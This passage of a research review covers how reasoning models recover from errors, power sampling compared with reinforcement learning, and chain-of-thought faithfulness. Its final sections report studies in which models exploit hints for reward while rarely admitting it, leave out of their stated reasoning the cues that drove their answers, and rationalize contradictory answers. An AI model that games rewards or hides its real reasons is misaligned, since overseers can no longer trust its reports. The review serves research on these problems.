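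Jeon and colleagues got a similar result with chains that had actually failed. They cut the chains at various points and added "Wait", "Hmm", an instruction to try another way, or an irrelevant word such as "turtle". None of these worked reliably better than continuing with nothing added. When they ended the model's turn and sent the same words as a new user message, the model succeeded much more often. Whether a model stays stuck therefore depends partly on how it treats its own unfinished text, not just on the text's content.

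They built a correction method on this, with one small program to flag chains that looked wrong and another to choose where to cut them. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six sets of mathematics problems. Their message was "Resolve this concisely", and the corrected chain had to fit within the original token limit, so some of the gain may have come from chains that now finished in time, not from corrected mistakes.

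### Larger models correct more errors

Correcting an error usually requires finding it, and newer models are much better at this. Von Recum and colleagues report results on a benchmark where a model has to find the first mistake in a chain. GPT-4 found it in 17–62% of cases, depending on the type of task, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 64–92%.

Model size also makes a large difference. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K problem and had them finish it. In one version, they changed the result of a calculation. The table shows the final accuracy for some of the models, each tested on 100 problems.

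| Model | Correct partial solution | Partial solution with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and gave the wrong answer, 27. In another, the partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also used 33, but it never mentioned the 89, so a reader couldn't tell from its chain which error it had avoided.

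Being larger helped models less when Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the units, for example by turning minutes into seconds. GPT-5.2 lost 8 percentage points and Qwen3 235B lost 7. Some of these losses may not reflect real errors, because many questions don't say which unit the answer should be in. The researchers also used short solutions to easy problems, and the models didn't write the faulty lines themselves. A model may be worse at spotting errors it was likely to make itself.

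### Why the recovery rates differ so much

The disruption study by von Recum and colleagues found almost complete recovery, while most of the failed chains in the study by Zhu and colleagues couldn't be rescued. One reason is that the studies used different problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so that any failure would come from the disruption, but this excluded cases in which a model doesn't know how to proceed. Zhu and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, studied failures on competition problems, many of which a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to solve from any starting point.

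How often models appear to recover also depends on which chains are studied. A failed chain is by definition one in which the model didn't recover. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its errors, someone who collects only wrong answers will mainly see the errors it didn't correct. Von Recum and colleagues started from successful chains, so the reasoning before each disruption had already led to a correct answer once. They also usually changed only the latest step, whereas a failed attempt may contain pages of work based on a false result.

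Models don't always recover from a bad start, even on easy problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, picked problems that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts. They then had it continue from the openings of its rare failed attempts. As these openings got longer, its success rate tended to fall towards zero, though not always steadily, while openings from correct attempts raised it. Some fall is inevitable, for the reason given above. But the result shows that a model can often fail when continuing from its own earlier text, even on a problem that it almost always solves.

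Training can improve a model's ability to get out of such positions. Kim and colleagues trained the model to continue from failed openings that gave it about an even chance of success. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%. The model recovered better from bad openings but benefited slightly less from good ones. This trade-off makes sense, because a model that abandons its earlier work more readily will sometimes abandon correct work.

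The small model's weakness also explains part of the difference. In a side experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's disrupted chain. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in about 65–68% of cases, regardless of which model had started the chain. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, recovered in 97–99%, even when it continued the small model's chain. At least on problems both models could solve, recovery depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. The findings about early errors and "tunnel vision" come from the same small model, so they probably overstate how easily a stronger model gets stuck.

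### Abandoned ideas and checks that change nothing

A reasoning model can also fail by abandoning a good line of reasoning too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1 used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. In one chain, a preview version of QwQ-32B started with a sound idea, dropped it after about 400 tokens, went through 24 others in the next 7,270, and ended with a guess.

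Frequent switching may be a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of failure, since a model with no good ideas will try many bad ones. To test this, two other models judged whether each abandoned idea could have led to the correct answer. They found at least one such idea in more than 70% of the wrong responses. But in a check on known cases, these judges wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ideas. If their mistakes were independent, a response with ten bad ideas and no good ones would have an 87% chance of appearing to contain a good one. The 70% figure is therefore unreliable, although individual chains like the one above are convincing.

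Wang and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They lowered the scores of words that introduce a new idea, such as "alternatively", so that the model stayed with each idea longer. This improved accuracy on several hard test sets without any retraining, which suggests that some of the switching was harmful. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. The problem persists, and *SteadyThought* (2026) proposes training models to stay with promising ideas.

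Models seem to need more doubt to leave a bad path and less doubt to stay on a good one. Both remedies require a reliable way to tell which path is good, and the checks that reasoning models write don't provide one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. They used another model to find every candidate answer in 3,427 chains per model, and looked at whether the text between consecutive candidates changed the answer. More than 90% of these passages confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

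Those percentages make the checks look somewhat worse than they are, because a check on a correct answer should confirm it. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means that the checks fixed, on balance, about one in seven of the wrong first answers. Kang and colleagues also counted only the checks that followed a complete answer. When a model catches a wrong step before giving its first answer, as those in the disruption study did, the correction counts towards the accuracy of that answer.

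The models also checked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more useful. Training on chains with many checks still helped. Kang and colleagues trained two models on chains that stopped after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. The longer chains raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

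## Whether more probable chains give better answers

Search errors and model errors both produce wrong answers, but better decoding can fix only search errors. If single chains fail mainly because decoding misses better chains to which the model already assigns higher probability, then sampling chains that are more probable as wholes should raise accuracy without new training or a verifier. In Saparov and He's logic puzzles, aiming for more probable proofs hardly helped. In October 2025, Karan and Du tried a stronger version of this approach on mathematics, code and science, and the gains rivalled those of reinforcement learning. A year later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on harder problems, and the gains mostly disappeared.

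### Sharpening whole chains

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution. It raises the probability of every complete chain $x$ to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(x)=\frac{P(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}P(x')^\alpha}.$$

If one chain is three times as probable as another, it becomes nine times as probable with α = 2 and 81 times as probable with α = 4, the value used in most of the experiments.

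Lowering the temperature to 1/α sounds equivalent, but temperature acts on one token at a time. The difference shows in the weight that each method gives to a first step $s$, where $r$ stands for everything that could follow it:

$$\text{power distribution: }\sum_r P(s,r)^\alpha\qquad\text{low temperature: }\Big(\sum_r P(s,r)\Big)^\alpha$$

The power distribution raises each chain's probability to the power α before adding them up, whereas low temperature raises the total for each step to that power. In the earlier tree of five chains, with α = 2, the power distribution gives step A a weight of 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.1312 and step B a weight of 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.18² = 0.1224, so A is more likely. Low temperature gives A 0.4² = 0.16 and B 0.6² = 0.36, which makes B even more likely than it was under the original model. B loses weight under the power distribution because its probability is spread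 over three middling chains, and squaring each one before adding reduces their total.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two weights differ only by a look-ahead factor, which is calculated by raising the probability of each possible continuation to the chosen power and adding the results. The factor is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for A and 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 for B. Multiplying 0.16 and 0.36 by these factors gives 0.1312 and 0.1224 again. For a real model, calculating the exact factor would require adding up an astronomical number of continuations.

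Squaring can also lower accuracy. In the tree, it raises the share of chains that answer 12 from 0.36 to 0.51 and cuts the share that answer 15 from 0.40 to 0.26, so it makes the results worse if the correct answer is 15 rather than 12.

### Sampling by rewriting

Nobody can compute the rescaling sum for a real model either. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio of two chains' probabilities, so the sum cancels out. Their version works as follows:

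1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The program accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(x')^\alpha}{P(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$
where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The second fraction corrects for the fact that some versions come up as proposals more often than others.
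4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds another block and the process repeats, for up to 16 blocks.

Suppose α = 2 and the current chain in the tree is the greedy one, which answers 20 and has probability 0.24. The model rewrites it from the start at the ordinary temperature of 1 and produces the chain that answers 12, which has probability 0.36. The first fraction is 2.25 and the second is 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67. Their product is 1.5, so the sampler always accepts the new chain. It would accept the reverse move two times in three. Because it sometimes accepts a less probable chain, the sampler can leave a local optimum.

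With enough rewrites, the samples follow the power distribution exactly, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Even with only ten rewrites per block, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens on MATH-500 as a single ordinary chain.

### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Besides MATH-500, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores are the percentages that the models solved with one final response:

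| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
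| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH-500 without training. But low temperature alone produced 63–77% of the improvement on that test, presumably because it avoids the unlikely tokens that cause errors in ordinary sampling. Taking whole chains into account added another 3 to 8 points.

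The HumanEval results are harder to interpret. The trained Phi model did worse than the untrained one, so beating the trained model means little. The baselines also depend heavily on the test set-up. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling in *Power-SMC*, about twice Karan and Du's figure and higher than their score for the trained version.

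Karan and Du were responding to a debate about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. According to the "sharpening" view, it adds little new and mostly concentrates probability on chains the base model could already write. They found some support for this on MATH-500, where the trained model's chains were among those with the highest probability per token under the base model.

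However, the sharpening view can mean either that the base model can already write the correct chains or that it assigns them higher probability than the wrong ones. If only the first is true, training has to supply information about which chains are correct, and searching for more probable chains cannot provide that information.

### Faster samplers and doubts about the target

Several methods from 2026 make power sampling faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor by sampling a few continuations for each promising token, which they report is more than ten times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings. Azizi and colleagues generate 64 chains in parallel, periodically copying those with high weights and dropping the others. This took 0.8–3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, while Metropolis–Hastings took 10–43 times as long and had similar accuracy.

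Zhou and colleagues keep the rewriting but start it where the entropy of the next token jumps, since such jumps often mark real decisions in the reasoning. Rewriting MATH-500 solutions from the largest jumps produced more varied answers than rewriting from the smallest. Choosing positions this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9%.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these gains don't come from the power distribution, because the samplers never reach it. At high powers, the Metropolis–Hastings version rarely accepted a rewrite unless it was more probable, so it was effectively a hill-climbing search. In a run of the parallel method, the 64 final chains had only six different openings among them. A cruder method, which generated 16 chains and kept and copied the four most probable every 64 tokens,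 scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the parallel method.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. An instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH-500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, but the base model collapsed into very short answers. This failure is milder than the empty translations that exact search produced, but has the same cause. The samplers that use less compute may work partly because they don't fully match the power distribution.

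Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a related problem. They took eight ordinary chains per problem and gave each a vote in proportion to the weight it would have under the power distribution with α = 4. Weighted votes did worse than equal votes in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model on olympiad-style mathematics. As in the tree, one highly probable chain can outweigh several moderately probable ones that agree on the correct answer. But the Nvidia model's 15.7% was also lower than the 21.5% it scored with a single random chain, so the chains to which it assigned the highest probability were worse than average. The other two models did better with weighted votes than with one chain.

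### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing duplicates of problems in the 2022 and 2023 AIME. They ran Karan and Du's sampler with its original settings on MATH-500 and the AIME, and repeated parts of the comparison with a larger Qwen3 model and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They limited every method's output to 8,192 tokens. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, and its "borrowed tokens" column comes from a separate experiment described below.

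| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning | Borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 84.37 | 85.25 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 74.60 | 78.53 | 89.26 | 87.74 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 46.80 | 49.65 | 59.27 | 57.50 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 | 23.13 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 | 27.08 |
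| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 22.92 | 21.04 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.83 | 23.33 | 20.42 | 26.25 | 25.42 |

On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.35 to 3.50 points, or 18–27% of what reinforcement learning added. These gains are much smaller than Karan and Du's, mainly because the baseline here was sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus cut-off, while theirs was sampling at a temperature of 1. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 79.5% on MATH-500 with the original power sampler, which was 21 points more than at a temperature of 1 (58.5%) but only about two more than at 0.25 (77.3%).

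Power sampling also made the smaller Qwen3 model more reliable rather than more capable. Over eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

The sampler brought no consistent gain on the AIME. The smaller model improved on the 2025 problems, but only to about the level of greedy decoding, and the larger one did worse than greedy decoding in both years. Some of the failures came from the sampler's effect on long texts. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

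These results don't rule out small gains on hard problems. On the 2026 AIME, Zhou and colleagues found that power sampling beat low-temperature sampling for all five models they tested, though the best score was only 13.1%. Qwen3-8B scored 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with rewriting at random positions and 10.3% with positions chosen by entropy. Zhou and colleagues used different problems and a lower token limit. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method, rewriting only at positions where a small program predicted that the base and trained models would differ most. Their method scored 9.84% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022–2025, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling.

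### Borrowing the trained model's choices

To find out where the gain from reinforcement learning comes from, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models on the same text. When the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, they added the trained model's token to the text. Otherwise they sampled from the base model.

The method raised pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 18.44%. The trained model scored 19.32%, so the method recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. On MATH-500, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain, depending on the model.

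The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response. The method is also closer to the trained model than that figure suggests, because the most likely token at every position is the trained model's first choice. Still, the result shows that the base model can write almost all of a successful solution once something else chooses the tokens where the two models disagree. Those choices affect all the text that follows, and the responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

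All 1,920 of these responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with this word and let it generate the rest, it scored 13.23%, recovering 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, so the 35% is approximate.

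*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Starting a base model's response with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its pass@1 from 41.5% to 76.9%, while random openings gave between 27.0% and 47.1%. A word like "Okay" probably leads the model to imitate long, careful solutions from its training data. It adds no mathematical knowledge, so the model must already have been capable of better answers than it gave with its usual openings.

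After the same opening, the trained model's later tokens added another 5.2 points on the AIME. To check whether this gain came from using a fixed token instead of sampling one, Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token at the positions where the models differed. That gave 14.74%, only 1.5 points more than the opening alone, so most of the later gain depended on the trained model's specific tokens.

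Many of those choices look unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three-quarters of the changes replaced ordinary words, and openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up about 2%. A few had an obvious effect. For example, one response added 404 and 405, then continued with "Wait" and checked for double-counting.

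Imitating such pauses with fixed rules made the base model worse. One rule inserted "Wait" wherever the model began a new section after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model wrote the word nearly six times per response. The benefit seems to come from pausing when there is something to check, which fits the mixed results of adding "Wait" to disrupted and failed chains.

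### Search errors and model errors

On MATH-500, some failures behave like search errors, since making chains more probable also makes them more accurate. But this method achieves less than half of the gain from reinforcement learning, so better decoding can fix only a limited part of the failures, even on fairly easy problems.

On the AIME, model errors look like the main cause. The base model's most probable chains don't reliably give better answers than its ordinary ones, and its own most probable tokens recover little of the improvement from the trained model's tokens. Neither result is conclusive, because the sampler may not have found the most probable chains, especially in responses thousands of tokens long. The most probable complete chain can also begin with a token that isn't the base model's most probable next token, as it does with step A in the tree.

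A more direct test would be to have the base model score the trained model's correct chains against the base model's own wrong ones. The test would need to correct for length, because the trained model's AIME responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248.

The base model can nevertheless solve many of these problems occasionally. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues found that it caught up with the trained model:

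| Method (Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems) | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% |
| Borrowed tokens | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% |

Some of these successes may be luck. With 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem, 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. Still, the results favour the weaker version of the sharpening view. The base model can already write correct solutions to many hard problems, but its own probabilities don't single them out. Reinforcement learning can do better because its rewards depend on the correct answers, which power sampling never uses.

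The last row suggests that training for accuracy may not require sacrificing variety. Borrowing tokens kept nearly all of the trained model's pass@1 and solved about 6 points more of the problems within 256 attempts. Choosing one of the two models for each whole response gave only 61.45%. The lead over the base model is less certain than the lead over the trained one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 10.71 points. The result also comes from combining two models, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning created reasoning that the base model could never produce.

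All of Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiments used Qwen3 models, and those with "Alright" and "Wait" used only the 4-billion-parameter one. The gap between power sampling and borrowed tokens on MATH-500 also appeared with Llama-3.2-3B, so it isn't unique to Qwen, but we can't tell from that result whether power sampling also fails on harder problems in other model families. A model trained on different text might respond to a different opening, or to none. The training also lasted only a few hundred steps, and Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that much longer reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve.

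## Tests of whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

The experiments on errors and recovery show that what a model has already written affects what it writes next, but not that a chain of thought gives the real reasons for an answer. Many researchers treat it as if it does. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

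Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers rely on comparisons. They add a cue to the question and check whether the chain mentions it, edit the chain and check whether the answer changes, or ask a question in two ways and check whether the answers are consistent.

### Planted cues

The best-known test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Each prompt contained several solved multiple-choice questions followed by a new one. In one version, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the solved examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question, even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought contained other reasons for choosing (A) and no mention of the pattern.

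The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the test compares prompts that differ only in a cue. If the cue changes the answer and none of the chains of thought mention it, the chains can't fully explain the answer.

The chain may still have affected the answer. The pattern may have led the model to write an argument for (A), and that argument may then have led it to answer (A). Such a chain helps to produce the answer but leaves out why the model argued for (A). Passing the test also proves little, because mentioning the cue discloses only one influence, and the rest of the chain may still be inaccurate.

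In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried this on reasoning models by adding hints to exam questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

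Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for hints about the model's own previous answer. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues more often than ordinary models, though the rates varied greatly from cue to cue.

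These rates may not apply to helpful hints, because Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, though that study used only one model and 445 logic puzzles.

### What counts as mentioning a hint

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the 39% in Anthropic's. The studies used different prompts, versions of the model and ways of judging whether a chain mentioned the hint. To measure the effect of the judging method, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second sent any chain without a match to a panel of three language models. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the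 hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage of chains that passed.

| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the second method but seventh with the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The methods' results differed most for the professor's opinion, where 97.3% of chains passed with the panel and 53.9% with Claude. Of these chains, 883 passed only with the panel and two passed only with Claude.

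Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. For example, a chain might mention that a professor favours B but contain only scientific arguments for B. The mention would alert a reader to the hint, but the stated reason would still be wrong if the professor's opinion changed the answer. Researchers can reasonably require either a mention of the hint or an acknowledgement that the model relied on it, so a percentage means little unless one knows which standard they used.

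The result also depends on which text researchers check. A reasoning model writes a chain and then a separate response to the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. A keyword appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used no keywords in its 819 responses. Some of the keywords, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", are common words that could appear in a chain for other reasons, so the 55.4% may be too high. Still, someone who reads only the response would miss much of the evidence that the model used a hint.

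### Cutting and editing the chain

Other tests change the chain but not the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences.

In their early-answering test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and had the model answer at once. If the model gave the same answer as with the full chain, the missing part made no difference to the answer. The last column of the table is zero if no cut changed the answer, and it rises with the number of cuts that did.

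| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of cutting the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On AQuA, the answer after the full chain differed from the no-reasoning answer more than 60% of the time, but on the two science sets it differed less than 10% of the time. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but barely raised accuracy, so it must have made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

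The test can't detect much dependence on the chain when questions are easy. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without a chain, the two answers can differ at most 8% of the time. An unchanged answer also shows only that the model didn't need the written chain, not that the chain is inaccurate. In the apples problem, a model might subtract and add internally, get 9, and then write out the same two steps. Lanham and colleagues accept this point and add that a chain can affect the answer and still be unfaithful.

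In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into the chain of thought, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The task was to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The original chain led to the correct answer, 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the chain.

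Inserting mistakes into the chain ranked the question sets in nearly the same order as early answering did. But the test is harder to interpret with reasoning models, because they often correct the mistake, as they did in the disruption study by von Recum and colleagues. The test counts an unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignored its chain, but the answer may be unchanged because the model used the chain and corrected the mistake.

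The results also bear on local optima. A bad step can do little harm on the easy science questions, where the answer hardly depends on the chain, but it can do greater harm on algebra, where the model relies on the chain much more. Chains that don't affect the answer should therefore tend to occur on different problems from chains that lead the model to a wrong answer.

A model might do useful work while writing the chain without putting that work into words. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with a row of dots. Accuracy didn't improve, as in a similar experiment by Wei and colleagues. The model therefore couldn't use meaningless text as extra thinking time, but it might still do unstated work while writing meaningful text.

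The model's choice of words might also carry hidden information, so researchers had another model paraphrase the chain. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against this. The disruption study, in which paraphrases lowered accuracy, doesn't contradict this result, because those paraphrases also removed expressions of doubt, which are a visible part of the reasoning.

### Model size

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each gave the same answer with a chain of thought as without one. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, matching answers became more common as models got larger or the sums got easier. The researchers concluded that getting faithful reasoning might require choosing a less capable model.

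Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other model families. They pointed out that a weak model may always favour the same letter. If it picks (A) with or without a chain, its answers match, but this has nothing to do with faithfulness. To correct for the habit, they measured how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options, and divided by that:

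$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{share of answers that match with and without a chain}}{\text{share of letters that match after shuffling the options}}$$

The correction greatly lowered the scores of the smaller, weaker models, so they no longer looked unfaithful. Among the Llama 2 models, the larger ones still changed their answers less, which supports part of the original finding. However, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score. A model that can answer a question correctly without a chain is unlikely to change its answer after writing one. The apparent decline in faithfulness may therefore mostly mean that larger models can answer more questions without a chain.

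### Contradictory answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains without planting cues or editing text. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents and incorrectly answered "no" again. Each chain looks reasonable on its own. Across 200 attempts at each question, the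 model answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

In the main test, 15 models answered 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and its wrong answers had to match that preference.

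| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The test finds only large, systematic contradictions, so more than 0.04% of the chains may have been unfaithful. A pair of questions passes if the model answers both correctly, even if the reasons it gives are made up.

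Some of the unfaithful pairs may be ambiguous questions. Earlier versions of the work reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, which fell after stricter filtering of ambiguous questions. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous. That is too few to explain the result for GPT-4o mini, but it could explain all of the roughly 18 pairs for DeepSeek-R1.

Another explanation is that the order of the names changes which facts a model recalls, and its stated reasoning follows faithfully from them. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across eight models), the facts changed but the type of argument didn't. In a median of 18%, including the river example, the type of argument changed while the facts stayed the same, which faulty recall can't explain. Tests on the models' internal activations suggested that the preference for "yes" or "no" was partly present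 before the chain of thought began.

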